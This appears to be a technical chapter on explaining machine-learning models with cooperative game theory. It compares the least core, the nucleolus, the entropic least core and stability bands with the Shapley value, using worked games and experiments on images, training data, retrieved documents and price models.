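The Shapley value lies in the core whenever the game is convex, meaning that a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. Suppose the players enter in some order and each receives its marginal contribution. Each member of a coalition S then gets at least what it would have added if only members of S had entered, in the same order. The contributions within S add up to v(S), so S gets at least its worth. This is true for every order, and therefore for the Shapley value, which is the average over all orders.

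The additive game and the pairs game from the discussion of interactions are both convex and have the same Shapley values as the patient game, (6, 6, 4). In the additive game, (6, 6, 4) is the only core allocation. In the pairs game, where no feature is worth anything alone, the core is large. Even its least core contains every allocation between (4, 8, 4) and (8, 4, 4), so an analyst needs a further rule to choose one.

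### The case for the least core

Yan and Procaccia (2021) were the first to propose the core for explaining machine-learning models, in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*. They choose the least-core allocation with the smallest sum of squares, called the *egalitarian least core*. It satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, but not linearity.

Yan and Procaccia argue that explanations don't need linearity. Researchers usually defend the axiom because it lets them define a separate game for each test case and add up a training example's scores across cases. Yan and Procaccia reply that an analyst can define a single game for the whole test set instead. Approximate core allocations also satisfy a weaker form of linearity. If one allocation leaves no coalition more than ε₁ short of its value in one game, and another leaves none more than ε₂ short in a second game,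 their sum leaves none more than ε₁ + ε₂ short in the combined game.

The least core is not linear, however, so two methods for computing Shapley values would not work for it. TreeSHAP scores each leaf of a tree separately and the nearest-neighbour shortcut scores each test case separately, so both need linearity to combine the scores.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that the egalitarian least core is nonlinear but satisfies efficiency, symmetry (equal treatment of interchangeable players), and a form of monotonicity. They conclude that linearity is the only axiom on their list that it violates. But Young's theorem implies that it must also violate strong monotonicity, since only the Shapley value satisfies that condition together with efficiency and symmetry.

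The violation appears in the game used earlier to illustrate Young's proof, where single players are worth 0, pairs 6 and all three players 12. Heart rate makes the same marginal contributions there as in the patient game, but its least-core share is 4 instead of 6. A player's least-core share can therefore change even when its marginal contributions stay the same.

Yan and Procaccia's main argument for the least core is that if people sell data to a model's developer, the payments should not give any group of sellers a reason to withdraw. Features can't withdraw, so this argument doesn't carry over directly to explanations of predictions.

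They also say that the Shapley value coincides with the egalitarian core in convex games. The pairs game is a counterexample, because equal shares of 5.33 lie in its core and have a smaller sum of squares than the Shapley value, (6, 6, 4). They don't expect models to produce convex games often, though, because extra features and training examples usually have diminishing returns. In their own data experiments, the estimated Shapley values were not close to the least core.

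### Sampling the constraints

With dozens of players, the linear program has too many constraints to solve in full. Yan and Procaccia therefore sample coalitions at random and keep only the constraints for those coalitions. Leaving out constraints cannot raise the smallest ε, so the sampled program never overestimates ε*.

Their first theorem concerns the proportion of coalitions that the resulting allocation leaves more than ε* short. To keep this proportion below δ with probability at least 1 − Δ, the number of sampled coalitions needs to be about

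$$\frac{n+\log(1/\Delta)}{\delta^2}$$

multiplied by an unspecified constant. With 64 players, δ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 6,700.

A second theorem replaces n with log n but allows every coalition a small extra shortfall. The required sample grows with the inverse square of that shortfall. For a two-class model whose accuracy is always at least 50%, an extra shortfall of 0.1 requires sampling about 290,000 coalitions for the same 64 players. Ignoring the constants, the second theorem requires a smaller sample than the first only when there are several thousand players or more.

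These guarantees cover most coalitions, but the most important ones may be rare. For example, if one of 64 features duplicates another, the constraint that limits its share comes from the coalition of the other 63. A random sample of a few thousand coalitions will almost certainly miss that coalition, so the sampled allocation can satisfy the theorem but give the duplicate far more than the exact least core would.

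### Tests on features and training data

Yan and Procaccia first tested the method on three datasets with 10 to 14 features, covering votes of US politicians, images of breast tumours and chemical analyses of wine. They trained a logistic regression on every subset of features, used its test accuracy as v, and calculated the exact least core. Allocations computed from a small sample of coalitions satisfied nearly all the constraints.

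They then valued 200 synthetic training examples and 600 images of dogs and fish, allowing each method between 5,000 and 50,000 calls to v. They ranked the examples, removed them 5% at a time, and retrained the model each time. The least core was clearly better than the Shapley estimates at identifying the most and least useful examples in the synthetic data, but only slightly better on the images.

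This tests which method works better on a small budget, and doesn't show that the least core is a better measure of value. On the synthetic data, truncated sampling needed 2.17 million calls for its Shapley estimates to converge, more than 40 times the largest budget. Yan and Procaccia also mislabelled a fifth of 1,000 emails and used the least core to find the wrong labels. This was much faster than random checking, but they didn't report a comparison with the Shapley value.

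Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated these experiments with mixed results.

| Claim about the least core | Result of the replication |
|---|---|
| A small sample satisfies most constraints | Confirmed |
| It finds the most useful examples better | Mostly confirmed, but by only about 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on the images |
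| It finds the least useful examples better | No clear winner on the synthetic data, and a difference of about 0.2 points on the images |
| It gives clean data a larger share as noise in the rest increases | Not confirmed: the share stayed roughly constant |
| It finds mislabelled examples well | Not reproduced with accuracy as v; with two other measures, Shapley estimates did as well or better |

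Leave-one-out did about as well as the game-theoretic methods on the synthetic data, so that dataset may be too easy to distinguish between the methods. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado would use a version of the Shapley value to find bad data, and perhaps the least core to find the most useful examples. They also point out a problem with basing payments on these values, since most examples' values were close to zero and repeating the calculation can change their order. Differences between typical contributors may therefore be mostly noise.

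### Solving without a linear program

Even with sampled constraints, a large linear program takes a long time to solve. Gemp and colleagues instead start with equal shares and correct them repeatedly. When their method finds a coalition whose members' shares total more than ε less than the coalition's value, it raises those shares equally, then adjusts everyone's shares to restore the overall total.

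In the patient game with ε = 5, each player starts with 5.33 points. A and C together need at least 11 but have only 10.67, so each gets another 0.17. Subtracting 0.11 from all three players brings the total back to 16 and leaves shares of (5.39, 5.22, 5.39). Repeating this for every coalition moves the shares towards (5, 5, 6). The full algorithm, *Core Lagrangian*, processes coalitions in batches and searches for the smallest ε at the same time.

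Gemp and colleagues compared Core Lagrangian with Yan and Procaccia's linear program on 2,500 random voting games with 100 players. Given equal running time, the largest excess, estimated from 50,000 coalitions, was generally smaller with Core Lagrangian. The linear program sometimes did better when a coalition needed about half of the expected total votes to win.

They also calculated feature importance on datasets of house prices, diabetes and breast cancer. The least-core and Shapley scores were correlated, most strongly when a few features dominated, but ranked the features differently. Neither rule is reliably better at ranking training data. With 50,000 calls, removing the examples that the least core ranked highest did more damage on the housing and diabetes data than removing those the Shapley value ranked highest. The Shapley value did better on 1,000 comparisons between chatbots'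 answers, used to estimate the chatbots' skill ratings.

Core Lagrangian never gives a player a negative share. This makes sense for payments, but it means the method can't identify a feature that lowers the model's output.

### Features that help only in poor contexts

The clearest disagreements between the two rules involve features that help when the model has little information but do harm when it has a lot. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, call these *contextual distractors*. Let D be a region of an image, treated as one player, and let C be the rest of the image. If v is the model's score for a chosen class, D is a contextual distractor of strength γ > 0 when

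$$v(N)-v(C)\ \le\ -\gamma$$

In other words, adding D to the rest of the image lowers the score by at least γ. The definition doesn't require D to raise the score in other contexts, although D does so in the most interesting cases.

The least core limits how much credit D can get. The rest of the image must get at least v(C) − ε*, so D gets at most v(N) − v(C) + ε*, which is its leave-one-out contribution plus the least-core value. The Shapley value has no such limit because it averages over all contexts. Let r_j be D's average contribution to coalitions of j other players, and let m be the number of other players. For every least-core allocation x,

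$$\phi_D-x(D)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{j=0}^{m}\left(r_j-r_m\right)-\varepsilon^*$$

The first term on the right is D's Shapley value minus its contribution to the complete image. If this difference exceeds ε*, the Shapley value gives D more credit than the least core does. Nagarajan and colleagues assume that D's average contribution never rises as the context grows, so the first term isn't negative. They prove a similar result for other semivalues and show that giving more weight to large contexts narrows the gap.

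The inequality also applies to features that aren't distractors. In the patient game, the Celsius reading's average contributions are 10, 8 and 0, and ε* is 5. The gap must therefore be at least 6 − 0 − 5 = 1, which equals the difference between the reading's scores of 6 and 5.

### A game with two distractors

*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with six players. Four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14 points, and two distractors add 5 each. A group earns a bonus of 60 points only if it includes all four useful players and neither distractor. The useful players are therefore worth 100 together, while all six are worth only 50.

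A distractor destroys the bonus only if it enters right after all four useful players and before the other distractor. This happens in one in every 30 orders, so the average loss is 60/30 = 2 points, and each distractor has a Shapley value of 5 − 2 = 3. Each useful player completes the bonus in one in every 60 orders, which adds 1 point to its score. The useful players get 7, 9, 13 and 15.

To find the least core, let y be the distractors' total share. The distractors are worth 10 by themselves, so their excess is 10 − y. The useful players are worth 100 by themselves and get 50 − y, so their excess is 50 + y. These two excesses add up to 60, so the largest excess of any coalition is at least 30, and it can equal 30 only if y = −20. Kera and colleagues' calculations confirm that some allocations leave no coalition with an excess above 30. Under the Shapley value, the useful players' excess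 is 56 points.

| | Four useful players | Two distractors | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 44 | 6 | 56 |
| Least core | 70 | −20 | 30 |

The least core gives the two distractors a combined −20, which shows the harm that averaging hides but doesn't measure it directly. The pair adds 10 points to an empty coalition and removes 50 when it joins the useful players, and −20 is the average of these two effects. The least core doesn't determine how the distractors divide the −20, and one solver gave them 5 and −25.

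The Shapley value can also reveal the harm if the analyst treats the two distractors as a single player. That player adds 10 points to coalitions of zero to three useful players and removes 50 from the coalition of all four, so its Shapley value is (4 × 10 − 50)/5 = −2. Removing the pair from the full set shows the harm more clearly, because the total rises from 50 to 100. Leave-one-out doesn't detect the harm when applied to each distractor separately, because the other one still blocks the bonus. The least core is therefore most useful when the analyst doesn't know in advance which players to group.

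### Markers, fires and flags

To test the theory on images, Nagarajan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 classifiers to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. They added a red marker to every dog image and to 30% of the cat images. The marker therefore indicated a dog, but it could also suggest a cat rather than a bird when little else was visible.

They divided each image into 64 patches and used the model's score for "cat" as v. For each model, they selected 100 correctly classified cat images in which the marker raised the score in the weakest fifth of contexts and lowered it in the strongest fifth. In ViT-B/16, for example, the marker raised the score by 0.92 on average in weak contexts and lowered it by 1.33 in strong ones. They estimated Shapley values from 100 joining orders and the least core from 6,400 random coalitions. The table shows the average score of the patches at least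 40% covered by the marker.

| Model | Shapley | Banzhaf | Least core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | 0.355 | −0.221 |

The results agree with the theorem's prediction, but they don't test its mechanism directly. The proof relies on the constraint for the complete image without the marker, which the sample almost certainly didn't include. The random coalitions included each patch with probability 1/2, so nearly all of them contained between 20 and 44 of the 64 patches. The marker lost credit because of its effect in these medium-sized coalitions.

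Another experiment suggests that much of the difference comes from how the rules weight large coalitions. Nagarajan and colleagues treated the marker as one player and tried versions of the Banzhaf value that include each of the other patches with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. As the probability rose, the marker's Banzhaf value minus its least-core share fell from 0.457 to −0.145 for ResNet-50, and from 1.742 to −0.093 for ViT-B/16. A semivalue that favours large coalitions can therefore give the marker about as little credit as the least core does. But Nagarajan and colleagues warn that such a rule may overlook features that really help in small coalitions.

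They also looked for natural distractors in Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people have judged whether the visual features that a classifier uses belong to the main object. In a photograph of a stove, a fire gets 3.60 from the Shapley value and 0.85 from the least core. The fire helps the model recognise a stove when little else is visible, but in one context that already showed much of the stove, adding the fire lowered the score from 9.00 to 7.80. In a photograph of a flagpole, the flag gets 3.76 from the Shapley value and 1.77 from the least core. Adding the flag to a context that already scored 9.87 lowered the score to 7.05.

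| Regions | Model | Shapley | Least core | Shapley gives more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 354 distractors | ResNet-50 | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| 200 controls | ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| 108 distractors | ViT-B/16 | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| 200 controls | ViT-B/16 | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

The researchers selected the distractors because their effect changed from positive to negative, and excluded such regions from the controls. The table therefore shows that the rules differ where the theory predicts, but not how common distractors are in ordinary photographs. Efficiency partly explains the opposite result for the controls. Both rules divide the same total, so any credit the least core removes from one region must go to others.

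These experiments can't establish which score is right. The fire helps the model recognise a stove in many partial images, but it lowers the model's score when most of the stove is visible. An analyst who already suspects the fire can measure its effect on the full photograph by covering it and running the model once. A large gap between the two rules is more useful for finding suspicious regions that nobody has thought to test.

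Sampling coalitions makes that search less reliable. Kera and colleagues calculated egalitarian least-core allocations for 60 artificial games with 10 or 14 players, and measured how well the scores separated distractors from other players, where 1 is perfect. The result was 1.00 with every coalition, 0.97 with half of them and 0.88 with a tenth. The same measure for useful players fell only to 0.98. With images, even a tenth of the coalitions is far too many to evaluate.

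### Paying the sources of an answer

When a language model answers a question from web pages, the players can be the pages' creators. If the payment is too low, they may refuse to let an AI company use their work, or license it elsewhere as a group. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) proposes dividing the value of such an answer with the least core rather than the Shapley value, because the least core limits how far any group's payment falls below the value the group could produce without the other creators.

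Suppose one page contains the complete answer, and two other pages each contain a different half of it. Let v be 1 if the available pages are enough to answer the question and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives 2/3 to the complete page and 1/6 to each of the others. The two partial pages get only 1/3 between them, although together they could replace the complete page. The egalitarian least core gives 1/2 to the complete page and 1/4 to each partial page, so the two partial pages together get as much as the complete one.

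The core is empty here, so neither allocation is in it. When v can only be 0 or 1, the core is non-empty only if the model needs one particular page to answer. Popular information usually appears on many pages, so no single page is essential. If ten pages each contain the full answer, both rules give each page 1/10, which is 0.9 less than the value it could provide alone. The least core minimises the incentive to leave, but that incentive can still be large.

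Harris and colleagues use *constraint generation* to avoid listing every coalition. They solve the linear program with constraints for only a few coalitions, search for others that the solution gives too little credit, add constraints for those, and solve it again. They repeat this until the search finds none. If adding pages never makes an answer worse, only the smallest sufficient coalitions need constraints. In the example, these are the complete page alone and the two partial pages together, so two constraints replace the full list.

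The program can search at random for groups that receive less credit than their value, or use a language model to suggest them. Harris and colleagues tested both approaches on 32 questions from each of two datasets, with 10 or 32 documents per question. Gemini 3 Flash answered each question from a subset of the documents, and a second call graded the answer. The researchers judged each allocation by how far the credit given to held-out random coalitions fell short of their value. They ignored the worst 1% because one grading mistake could otherwise determine the result.

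With 32 documents from BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark, random search reached an underpayment of about 0.64 after a median of 2,200 calls, while Yan and Procaccia's method needed 8,192 calls to reach the same level. Searches guided by a language model stopped after a median of 64 to 145 calls, with underpayments between 0.51 and 0.80 across the two datasets.

However, the faster searches could be unfair to creators. In some versions, up to 47% of the documents labelled as containing the full answer got no credit, although at most 2% of the irrelevant documents got any. Yan and Procaccia's method missed only 3.6% of the documents with the answer but gave credit to 72% of the irrelevant ones. Some of these errors may come from the labels, since only 64% of the BrowseComp-Plus documents marked as sufficient led to the right answer on their own.

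Grading mistakes can also change the least core itself. In an example adapted from Harris and colleagues, the correct answer requires all of the first 16 documents out of 32, but the grader also accepts any set that contains all of the last 16. The grader is wrong about only one coalition in 65,000, yet the least-core value ε* rises from 0 to 1/2, and half of the credit moves to documents that don't contribute to a correct answer. Harris and colleagues prove that the error in ε* can't exceed the grader's average error under the worst *balanced* distribution of coalitions, one that includes every player equally often. Here the bound is 16/17, well above the actual error of 1/2, because a balanced distribution can put nearly all its weight on coalitions that the grader gets wrong.

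## How is one allocation chosen among the most stable ones?

The least core often contains more than one allocation, all with the same largest excess. An explanation needs one score per player, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one allocation. The choice affects the individual shares but not the limit on a distractor's credit, which Nagarajan and colleagues proved for every allocation in the least core.

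In the six-player game with two distractors, every least-core allocation gives the four useful players a total of 70 points and the distractors a total of −20, but the allocations can divide these totals differently. Kera and colleagues compared several ways of dividing them.

| Player | Direct contribution | Shapley value | Linear program | Minimum norm | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
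| Useful 2 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful 3 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful 4 | 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 5 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |

Without a further rule, a linear-programming solver returns whichever optimal allocation it reaches first. Here the result violates symmetry, because it gives different values to two identical distractors.

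### Minimum norm and the nucleolus

Among the most stable allocations, the *minimum-norm* rule picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the egalitarian least core. The rule satisfies symmetry because replacing two interchangeable players' unequal shares with their average would reduce the sum of squares without increasing the largest excess. But it also makes other players' shares more equal wherever the constraints allow. In the six-player game, it gives 17.5 points each to the player who adds 6 and the player who adds 14.

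The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, extends the idea behind the least core by minimising the largest excess, then the next largest, and so on until only one allocation remains. Game theorists call the version used here the *prenucleolus* because it allows a player's share to fall below its stand-alone worth.

In the six-player game, the largest excess is 30, both for the four useful players together and for the two distractors together. The next-largest excesses belong to coalitions of both distractors and one useful player, and each equals 30 minus the amount by which the useful player's share exceeds its direct contribution. The useful players have 70 points to share and directly contribute 40, so the nucleolus gives each of them 7.5 points more than its contribution, which minimizes the largest of these excesses. It then divides the distractors' combined share of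 −20 equally between them, which minimizes the larger of their individual excesses.

The nucleolus can be computed with a sequence of linear programs. In the pairs game, no feature is worth anything alone, A and B are worth 8 together, each of them is worth 4 with C, and all three are worth 16. The first program minimises the largest excess. The minimum is −4, which C alone and the pair AB both reach, and this fixes C's share at 4. The second program keeps those two excesses at −4 and minimises the largest of the others, which are −x_A and −x_B. That largest excess is lowest when A and B split the remaining 12 equally, so the nucleolus is (6, 6, 4).

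Each program must fix only coalitions whose excess is the same in every optimal allocation. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) includes a game in which players 1 and 2 earn a point together, players 2 and 3 earn another, and player 4 adds nothing. The nucleolus is (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). A program that fixes every coalition with the largest excess in the solver's first answer can instead return (1, 0, 1, 0), which gives nothing to player 2, who belongs to both pairs.

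### Can sampling find the nucleolus?

Sampling coalitions works much less well for the nucleolus than for the least core. Yan and Procaccia call an allocation approximately right if nearly every coalition's excess is close to its excess under the true nucleolus. They consider games with at least nine players, in which coalition values lie between 0 and 1. If an algorithm must get more than 99.5% of excesses right to within less than 0.02, and succeed more than a fifth of the time for every game and every way of sampling, it needs a number of coalitions that grows at least in proportion to

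$$2^{n/3}$$

For the least core, the number grows only in proportion to n. With 100 players and 0.5% of coalitions allowed to miss the target, the two formulas give about 11 billion coalitions for the nucleolus and 4 million for the least core, ignoring constant factors. The least core needs fewer coalitions because it sets one limit for all of them, while the nucleolus depends on each coalition's excess.

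This is a worst-case result, but Yan and Procaccia also had difficulty in practice. On their datasets with 10 to 14 features, even when they sampled many coalitions, the resulting allocation got most coalitions' excesses wrong by more than 0.01.

### The entropic least core

Kera and colleagues approximate the nucleolus with the *entropic least core*. It replaces the largest excess with a smooth function and finds the efficient allocation that minimises it:

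$$\varepsilon_\eta(x)=\eta\log\sum_{S}e^{\,e_S(x)/\eta}$$

Here e_S(x) is the excess of coalition S, and the sum covers every coalition except the empty set and the full set. The *temperature* η controls the smoothing. At a low temperature, the coalitions with the largest excesses dominate the sum, but the others still have some influence.

The function has exactly one minimum at every temperature η, and Kera and colleagues prove that the minimizing allocation approaches the nucleolus as η approaches zero. If the sum has M coalitions, this allocation's largest excess is at most η log M above the least-core value. With 16 players and η = 0.002, that bound is 0.022.

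The algorithm starts with equal shares and repeatedly moves credit towards the players who appear most often in under-credited coalitions. It lowers the temperature in nine stages, from 1 to 0.002. In the six-player game, its result matches the nucleolus to one decimal place. The table gives average running times on the datasets that Yan and Procaccia used for features, excluding the time to calculate the coalitions' values.

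| Features | Entropic least core | Nucleolus by linear programs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.09 seconds | 1 second |
| 13 | 1.1 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 16 | 5.4 seconds | 36 minutes for the half of runs that finished within an hour |

The nucleolus program in this comparison was slow because it solved a separate linear program for each coalition to decide whether to fix it. Delbianco and Tohmé instead use *dual multipliers*, numbers the solver already produces that show which constraints determine the optimum. Their program found the nucleolus of a 15-feature game in about three seconds. Much of the entropic method's speed advantage may therefore come from being compared with a slow nucleolus program, although the games and computers differed.

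Computing the entropic least core also requires the value of every coalition. A graphics processor could compute it for 24 players, or almost 17 million coalitions, within a ten-minute limit. A prompt with 64 sentences as players has far too many coalitions for this method.

Sampling coalitions would make larger games possible, but it mainly worsens detection of harmful players, as it does with the minimum-norm rule. With a tenth of the coalitions sampled in Kera and colleagues' artificial games, the entropic least core scored 0.98 out of 1 for detecting useful players and 0.86 for detecting harmful ones.

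The difference arises because a distractor does harm in only a few coalitions. In the six-player game, only the coalition of all four useful players and no distractor earns the bonus of 60 points, and a small sample of coalitions will probably not include it. A useful player adds its direct contribution to almost any coalition, so even a small sample shows that it helps.

The choice of rule also affects how well the scores rank the distractors by harm. When the scores were computed from every coalition, the minimum-norm rule ordered only a third of pairs correctly, counting ties as errors, and the entropic least core did better. The Shapley value ordered every pair correctly but did not give negative credit to 36% of the distractors.

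The choice made less difference for training data. Kera and colleagues removed up to 35% of the examples, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and averaged the accuracy of the retrained models. On synthetic data, this average was 0.36 to 0.50 percentage points lower with the entropic least core than with the minimum-norm rule, so the entropic scores were slightly better at finding useful examples. On images of dogs and fish, the two rules differed by less than 0.1 points.

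### An argument against linear rules

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* considers rules other than the least core that also give up linearity. Its main argument concerns the *null space* of the Shapley value, the set of games in which every player's Shapley value is zero. Adding one of these games to another game changes the coalitions' values without changing any player's Shapley value.

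The paper scores a ranking by adding players to a coalition from first to last and summing the coalition's worth after each addition. A high total means that the ranking puts helpful players early. The paper proves that, with three or more players, the possible rankings can be divided into at least two groups so that, for any game and any of these groups, adding some game from the null space moves all the best rankings into that group. The Shapley values stay the same, so they can't show which group to choose from.

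The patient game and the additive game both have Shapley values of (6, 6, 4), but their best orders differ. In the additive game, the order A, B, C is best, with a total of 6 + 12 + 16 = 34. In the patient game, that order gives 10 + 10 + 16 = 36, but A, C, B gives 10 + 16 + 16 = 42, because heart rate is more useful than a second temperature reading.

A nonlinear rule wouldn't solve this problem. The two temperature readings are interchangeable, so any rule that satisfies symmetry gives them the same score, and heart rate can't rank between them. More generally, any practical rule that reduces 2ⁿ values to n scores will give the same scores to many different games. The null-space argument is therefore a better reason to distrust rankings based on one score per player than to prefer nonlinear rules.

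The paper also gives two four-player games in which ranking by Shapley value is the best possible, but becomes the worst possible when the games are added together. A random search found this example immediately, so such reversals are not hard to construct, but the paper doesn't show how often they occur with real models.

Its proposed alternative is the *p-norm* rule, which fits an additive game to the coalitions' values by minimising

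$$\sum_S\left|\,b+\sum_{i\in S}x_i-v(S)\right|^p$$

The constant b is fitted along with the x's, which are the players' scores. When p = 2, the scores are the Banzhaf values. With more than two players, no other p greater than 1 gives a linear rule. A higher p puts more weight on the largest errors, and in the limit only the largest one matters. The limiting rule resembles the least core, except that giving a coalition too much credit also counts as an error, and the scores don't have to satisfy efficiency. In the patient game, this rule gives (8, 8, 6) with b = −2, and no coalition's predicted value is wrong by more than 4.

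The researchers tested these rules on small tree ensembles trained on 12 datasets, using 100 cases from each. With p = 5, the rule produced better rankings than both the Banzhaf value and the best of ten versions of Beta Shapley on eight datasets. The egalitarian least core did so on five. Most of the differences were small, and no rule was best on every dataset. The test covers only the rankings, so it can't show whether the sizes of the scores are meaningful.

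### Objections and counter-objections

The *bargaining set*, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced in 1964, uses a weaker idea of stability than the core. It allows a coalition to have a complaint, provided that someone can answer it.

Player i can make an *objection* against player j by forming a coalition without j and dividing its worth so that every member gets more than their current share. Player j can make a *counter-objection* by forming a coalition without i that can give every member at least their current share and match i's offer to anyone in both coalitions. An objection is *justified* if it has no counter-objection. The bargaining set contains every efficient allocation with no justified objection.

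In the glove game, the Shapley value gives 8 dollars to the owner of the right glove and 2 to each owner of a left glove. The right-glove owner can object to one left-glove owner by offering 3 dollars to the other and keeping 9. The excluded player can't respond, because left gloves are worth nothing without a right one. The objection is justified, so the Shapley allocation is outside the bargaining set.

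In the patient game, by contrast, the Shapley value (6, 6, 4) is in the bargaining set even though it is outside the least core. The Celsius reading has an objection against the Fahrenheit reading, because the Celsius reading and heart rate are worth 16 together but get only 10. One such objection gives heart rate 9 and the Celsius reading 7. The Fahrenheit reading can answer it, because it is also worth 16 with heart rate, which is enough to give heart rate the same 9 and the Fahrenheit reading 7. Every other objection has a similar answer.

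The bargaining set always contains the core, because an objection requires a coalition with a positive excess. It also contains the nucleolus, even when the core is empty. Checking whether another allocation is in the bargaining set is harder. Delbianco and Tohmé's exact test solves a linear program for each objecting coalition and each pair of players it separates, which is practical for up to about ten players. *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994) proves that this check is NP-hard even when all interactions are between pairs of players.

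### When the nucleolus equals the Shapley value

Delbianco and Tohmé apply these ideas to a global explanation of a model. In their *explained-variance game*, a coalition's worth is the variance of the predictions when only its features vary and the others stay at a fixed baseline b, such as their averages:

$$v(S)=\mathrm{Var}\left[f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})\right]$$

Unlike Shapley effects, this game never gives credit to a feature that the model ignores.

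For a linear model, the game has a simple structure. If feature i has coefficient βᵢ, and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of features i and j, the Harsanyi dividends are

$$\Delta(\{i\})=\beta_i^2\sigma_{ii},\qquad \Delta(\{i,j\})=2\beta_i\beta_j\sigma_{ij}$$

Coalitions of three or more features have zero dividends. For example, if a model adds two features that each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, each feature is worth 1 alone and the pair is worth 3. The pair's dividend is the remaining 1, which comes entirely from the correlation.

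The nucleolus equals the Shapley value when no interaction involves more than two players. Let c(S) be the total dividend of all pairs with one member inside S and one outside. The Shapley value gives S its own worth plus half of c(S), so S has an excess of −c(S)/2, as does the group of players outside S. These two excesses add up to −c(S) under any efficient allocation, so lowering one raises the other.

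Suppose someone moves away from the Shapley value. Among the coalitions whose excess changes, take one that had the highest excess under the Shapley value. Either its excess or its complement's rises, while all larger excesses stay the same. Every change therefore makes the ordered list of excesses worse, so the Shapley value is also the nucleolus. In the pairs game, for example, both are (6, 6, 4).

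Deng and Papadimitriou had already proved this for games in which a coalition's worth is the total weight of the links between its members. Kar, Mitra and Mutuswami (2005), in *On the coincidence of the Prenucleolus and the Shapley Value*, extended it to any game in which, for each player, the player's marginal contributions to two groups add up to the same number however the other players are divided into those groups.

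This condition means that the odd part of the game, which determines the Shapley values, is additive. The even part can contain interactions of any size. The nucleolus can therefore differ from the Shapley value only if the game has interactions among three or more players, but such interactions don't guarantee a difference. *Coincidence of the Shapley value with other solutions satisfying covariance* (Yokote, Funaki and Kamijo, 2017) gives the exact condition for all games.

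### Stability bands and phone prices

Delbianco and Tohmé suggest reporting a *stability band* for each feature alongside the nucleolus. The band runs from the feature's lowest share to its highest share in the core, or in the least core if the core is empty. In a convex game, it runs from the feature's stand-alone worth to its leave-one-out contribution. In the pairs game, the bands are 0 to 12 for both A and B, and 0 to 8 for C. If no interaction involves more than two features, the Shapley value is at the centre of every band.

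A wide band means there are many stable ways to divide the credit. A feature with a narrow band may still interact with other features. In the patient game, the least core is a single point, so the bands have no width even though the features interact strongly.

Delbianco and Tohmé first tried the method on a linear model of log price for 807 mobile phones. The fitting procedure dropped memory and screen size, leaving five features. The game is convex, so the core contains the Shapley value. The table compares it with a common summary of SHAP, in which the analyst averages the absolute SHAP scores and rescales the averages to add up to 100%.

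| Feature | Nucleolus and Shapley value | Stability band | Average absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | 46.6% | 30.0–63.3% | 42.5% |
| Storage | 30.0% | 16.0–43.9% | 25.9% |
| Battery | 16.3% | 5.9–26.7% | 17.2% |
| Main camera | 6.7% | 4.5–8.9% | 12.6% |
| Front camera | 0.4% | 0.1–0.7% | 1.9% |

The SHAP summary assigns both cameras shares above their bands. Rating, storage and battery together account for about 90.5% of the variance, but the summary assigns them only 85.6%. Rating therefore has a justified objection against the main camera. In a similar summary of LIME scores, there is also a justified objection through the same three features, with a larger excess of 7.3%.

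The phone example shows that an average absolute SHAP score is not a share of variance, but it does not show that the Shapley value is unstable. Variance depends on the square of an effect, while the SHAP summary uses its absolute size. Suppose one feature's effect is always +3 or −3, and a second, independent feature's effect is always +1 or −1. Their average absolute effects are 3 and 1, so the summary gives them 75% and 25%, but their shares of the variance are 90% and 10%. The first feature would then have a justified objection even without any interactions.

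The bands also don't measure statistical uncertainty. When Delbianco and Tohmé refitted the model on 50 resampled datasets, 74% of the new nucleolus shares fell inside the original bands. The core was empty in 58% of the resamples, although the least-core value was never more than 1.4% of the variance.

### A forecaster with an empty core

The second example is a boosted-tree model that predicts the size of retail orders from 15 features. On later orders, it did slightly worse than always predicting the average (R² = −0.033). The scores can therefore explain what the model does, but not what makes customers order more.

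Delbianco and Tohmé calculated the value of all 32,768 coalitions on 500 orders. The core is empty, and every allocation leaves some coalition short by at least 61% of the total variance. Up to five features interact strongly, so the nucleolus can differ from the Shapley value. The table shows three features related to price.

| Feature | Nucleolus | Stability band | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
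| Unit cost | 0.434 | 0.395 to 0.496 | 0.322 |
| Unit price | 0.169 | 0.135 to 0.183 | 0.093 |
| Margin | −0.197 | −0.296 to −0.104 | −0.011 |

The largest difference, for margin, is about 0.19. The Shapley value falls outside the bands for six of the 15 features and leaves one coalition short by 79% of the variance instead of 61%.

Any two of cost, price and margin determine the third, so changing the cost while holding price and margin at their averages gives the model a combination that no real order could have. The 15 features' separate variances add up to 2.39 times the variance of the full model's predictions, which suggests that the game depends heavily on such unrealistic inputs. Delbianco and Tohmé interpret margin's negative share as a sign that it offsets variation from cost and price, but that share and the empty core may reflect the choice of baseline more than how the model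 handles real orders.

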